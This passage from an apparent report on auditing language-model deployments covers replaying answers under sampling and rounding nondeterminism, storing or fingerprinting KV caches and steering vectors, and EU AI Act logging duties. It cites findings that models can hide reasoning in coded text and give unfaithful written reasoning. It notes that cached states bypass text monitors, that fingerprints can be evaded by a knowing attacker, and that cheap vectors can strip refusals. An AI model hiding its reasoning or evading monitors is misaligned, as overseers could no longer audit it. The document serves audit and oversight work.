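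*Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (2026) describes a strict form of replay for a surgical robot. The audit recomputes each command from the logged observation, the saved model and the settings. It uses the stored intermediate values only for comparison, so errors in them can't carry over into the recomputed values. The audit then switches off a single rule. If that rule had limited the command, the command should change in a direction predicted beforehand. Otherwise, it should stay the same.

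The same procedure works for modules:

1. Rerun the conversation with every module on. If the recorded answer doesn't come back, find out what is missing from the record before going further.
2. Switch one module off, keep everything else the same and start from an empty KV cache.
3. Repeat this for each module, and then for combinations.

Testing combinations of modules matters because the adapter and the supplier's cache may each be enough to produce the answer "excluded". Removing only one would then leave the answer unchanged, and the auditor might wrongly clear both. The company has four modules that write to the activations, so there are only 16 on/off combinations to run. An adapter that has been merged into the model's weights can't be switched off, so the company also has to keep the weights from before the merge.

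*ReplayLens* (2026) takes the same approach with agents that learn from past results. It changes only the history an agent receives and keeps the agent, the new task and the scoring fixed. Similarly, a replay couldn't isolate the module's effect if it also changed the host model or the threshold.

### Sampling

Most servers choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. A stored seed reproduces the noise. Suppose the answer depended on one token, and the scores and noise were:

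| | "covered" | "excluded" | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module on, original noise | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.6 + 0.3 = 2.9 | "excluded" |
| Module off, original noise | 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.0 | 2.2 + 0.3 = 2.5 | "covered" |
| Module off, new noise | 2.5 + 0.1 = 2.6 | 2.2 + 1.2 = 3.4 | "excluded" |

With the original noise, the module changed which token was sampled. An auditor without the seed might get the result in the last row and conclude that the module had no effect. The probabilities are more informative than any single draw. If these are the only two possible tokens, the module raised the chance of "excluded" from 43 to 65 percent.

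Once one token differs, the two answers diverge, and comparing them word by word means little. The auditor can instead feed the recorded answer through the model with the module on and then off, and compare the probabilities at each token. This also takes less time than generating a new answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking that a provider runs the model it advertises, notes that models often process existing text three to five times as fast as they generate it.

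### Rounding

Even with the right seed, the same model can give different answers to the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test that sent one prompt to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times. The model always took the most probable token, yet it produced 80 different answers.

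*The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of this to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. An answer from March may therefore have depended slightly on how many other people were using the service.

Software changes can reduce the differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that computing with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues keep the weights at 16 bits but do the additions in 32 bits and in the same order on every GPU. To get exact replays, the company would have to use such software in the live service. If only the auditor used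 it, the reruns would match each other but might not match the answer from March.

Without such software, the auditor can measure the ordinary variation between runs and compare the module's effect with it. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, a trusted copy with the same seed chose the same token as the provider more than 98 percent of the time, so rounding alone might change up to six tokens in an answer of 300. Suppose the copy differs from the record at five tokens with the module on. If it differs at 40 with the module off, the module clearly had an effect, but if it differs at only six, the auditor can't conclude that from the replay.

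### Lost caches

The supplier has replaced its model, so it may be impossible to recompute the cache it sent in March. The company can still rerun the conversation without the cache, but it can't do the first step, which is to rerun it with everything on. If the new answer differs from the one in March, the cause could be the missing cache or anything else missing from the record.

*Transfiver* (2026) proposes a test for such gaps. The operator saves the system's state, restores it in a fresh process and gives it the same next input with the same randomness. If the output differs from the original, something outside the saved state affected it, such as a cache that nobody logged. The company could run this test on a few conversations every week instead of waiting for a complaint.

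### What to store, sample or hash

Llama 3.1 8B has the same dimensions as Llama 3 8B, and a 16-bit number takes up 2 bytes. A steering vector of 4,096 numbers therefore takes up 8,192 bytes (8 KB). The KV cache holds 65,536 numbers per token, which take up 131,072 bytes (128 KB).

| Item | Size | For 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering vector | 8 KB in total | 8 KB |
| Changing write at one layer | 8 KB per token | 82 MB |
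| Changing write at all 32 layers | 256 KB per token | 2.6 GB |
| Full KV cache | 128 KB per token | 1.3 GB |
| Hash of any of these | 32 bytes in total | 32 bytes |

The company can keep every vector, adapter file, seed and strength in full. What an adapter or controller writes can take up more space than the cache, but the company rarely needs to store these writes because it can recompute them from the module's file and the recorded input. Storing a small sample of them is enough to check that the recomputation works.

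The supplier's caches take up the most storage. With 10,000 conversations a day of 2,000 tokens each, they come to 2.6 TB a day, or about 480 TB in six months. A random 1 percent sample would need only 4.8 TB, but it would have a 99 percent chance of missing the burst-pipe conversation. The company should therefore also keep the caches from conversations that people are likely to dispute, such as those that mention an exclusion or trigger the fraud monitor. Others can recover customers' words from a cache, so the company should encrypt these copies, store them apart from the ordinary logs, and set a date for deleting them.

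For the remaining caches, the company can keep a hash of each and require the supplier to retain either the caches or the model version that produced them. A hash can confirm that a retained cache is the original, but it can't be used to check a recomputed cache, because a single rounding difference changes the whole hash.

Karvonen and colleagues offer an alternative that tolerates rounding. They multiply an activation by a random matrix with only a few rows and store the result as a fingerprint. In the two-number model, a matrix with the single row (0.8, 0.6) turns the activation (5, 2) into the fingerprint 5.2. A rerun that gives (5.01, 2) has a fingerprint of 5.208, which is close enough to match. If someone had removed the refusal component, the activation would be (2.24, −1.68) and the fingerprint 0.784. In their hardest test, about 7 bytes per token were enough to detect almost perfectly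 when a cache had been stored at lower precision. They didn't test steering vectors, and an attacker who knows the random matrix could choose a write that leaves the fingerprint unchanged. A matching fingerprint also shows only that the text and the activations belong together, not that the model chose the text itself.

### Losing the record that people can read

With all this in place, an auditor can rerun a case, but most of the record is still numbers that nobody can read. Cárdenas Piepereit treats this as a safety problem. When agents exchange text, filters can scan the messages and auditors can read them later. An operator who replaces the text with internal states to save time prevents both, even without intending to hide anything. Cárdenas Piepereit also cites 2023 work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can learn to hide their reasoning by writing it in code if training rewards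 it. Auditors can at least study coded text, but with transferred states "there is no text to read, encoded or otherwise."

This argument is strongest for models that exchange caches. It is weaker for a bullet-point vector, which leaves the transcript intact and adds one cause that the transcript doesn't show, because a log entry can record that cause.

Text sent between models gives an auditor a record of what one model passed to another, even if the reasons it states are false. If the supplier's model could send only text, an auditor could read everything the host model received from it, change a sentence and rerun the host model. One objection is that text was never a reliable record, since Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that a model's written reasoning can misreport the computation behind its answer. This is a good reason not to accept the assistant's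 own account of why it rejected a claim, but it does much less to weaken text as a record of what one model sent another. Tong and Yu point out that written reasoning becomes part of the input for later steps, so it is a cause of the answer even when it describes the computation badly. A hidden code in the text would also make it a less reliable record of what the supplier's model sent.

Operators can also store internal states and decode them. Storage helps a lot, because an auditor with the March cache can test whether it changed the answer without decoding it. Decoding is less dependable. Tong and Yu propose attaching a read-only component that turns the activations at each layer into likely words. For Llama 3 8B, they estimate that reading every layer would add 241 percent to the computation, so reading every eighth would add about 30 percent. They acknowledge that the readout loses information,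 doesn't show what caused the answer and could itself be tampered with. Sinha treats decoded descriptions as noisy evidence and cites Dingeto (2026), who found that the training objective leaves most of the individual claims in these descriptions unconstrained.

An auditor can therefore use stored states to check whether a cache affected the host model's answer, and can decode them for clues about why, but neither method reveals everything the cache contained. Sending a readable summary with the cache doesn't solve this, because nothing ensures that the summary matches the cache. For decisions that customers may contest, the company would do better to have the supplier's model send text, or to let the host model answer alone.

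### Signatures and lists of components

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a model-signing format in which one signature covers a list of hashes for all the files in a bundle, such as weights, settings and datasets. It accepts any model format, so a publisher could include a steering vector and the texts used to make it. In IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for one of its Granite models, the user downloads the files and runs a program that compares the folder with the signed list. A valid signature doesn't show which files the server loaded, at which layer and strength it applied a vector, or what a module wrote into the activations.

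In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes signing the running model and each of its outputs as well. These signatures could cover runtime modules if the signed details included them, but the draft is not a standard.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. CycloneDX, a format for these lists from the security non-profit OWASP, has had an entry type for machine-learning models since 2023. An operator can list a steering vector as a file, with its hash, and record its layer and strength in custom fields. OWASP's 2025 list of the main risks for language-model applications names malicious LoRA adapters as a supply-chain risk and recommends signatures, file hashes and an up-to-date inventory. The same advice makes sense for steering vectors, but a received cache is new for every request, so it doesn't fit a list of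 fixed components.

Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that a related European standard was at the enquiry stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European version. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* describes typical logs as covering inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. Such a log would not record a change in steering strength unless the operator counted it as a new model version.

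### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main rule on logs, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, applies only to high-risk systems. It requires them to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and it mentions neither activations nor modules. The wording doesn't settle whether logs must cover a module that changes the answers, though a regulator could reasonably argue that logs can't reveal a substantial modification if they omit one. Providers and deployers must keep their logs for at least six months, according to the vendor Flux Point Studios.

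These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Most systems already on the market when the duties start to apply will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and it is unclear whether adding a steering vector would count. The insurance company's assistant is probably not high-risk if it only answers questions about home insurance, whereas assessing risks or setting prices for life or health insurance is a listed use.

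Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on its provider's duties. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE discusses a personnel department that adjusts the weights and cut-off in a recruitment tool, which is similar to changing steering strength. The adjustment may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. The answer depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated the change, so it can help a provider to have a range of vectors and strengths assessed from the start.

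CERRE also describes a hospital where an update to one system changes the inputs of two others, which may then work worse even though nobody modified them. The supplier's new model could affect the insurance company's monitor in the same way. The amended Act calls for Commission guidelines on logging and on responsibilities along the supply chain. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems address modular systems whose components jointly influence a decision, so those guidelines may help with these cases.

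Under a separate test in the European Commission's guidelines (2025), someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If nobody can estimate that compute, the threshold for an ordinary model is a third of 10²³ operations. Computing a steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B from 40 texts of 100 tokens takes about 6 × 10¹³ operations, roughly 500 million times less than that threshold.

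Compute is a poor measure of what a module can do, because a vector that removes most refusals takes very little compute to produce. The guidelines call the threshold indicative, which leaves room to consider a module's effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it more like a fixed rule. The passage on modifications gives fine-tuning as one way to modify a model but doesn't mention runtime changes to activations. In practice, someone who adds a steering vector or a small adapter is very unlikely to become the model's provider, however much the module weakens the model's refusals.
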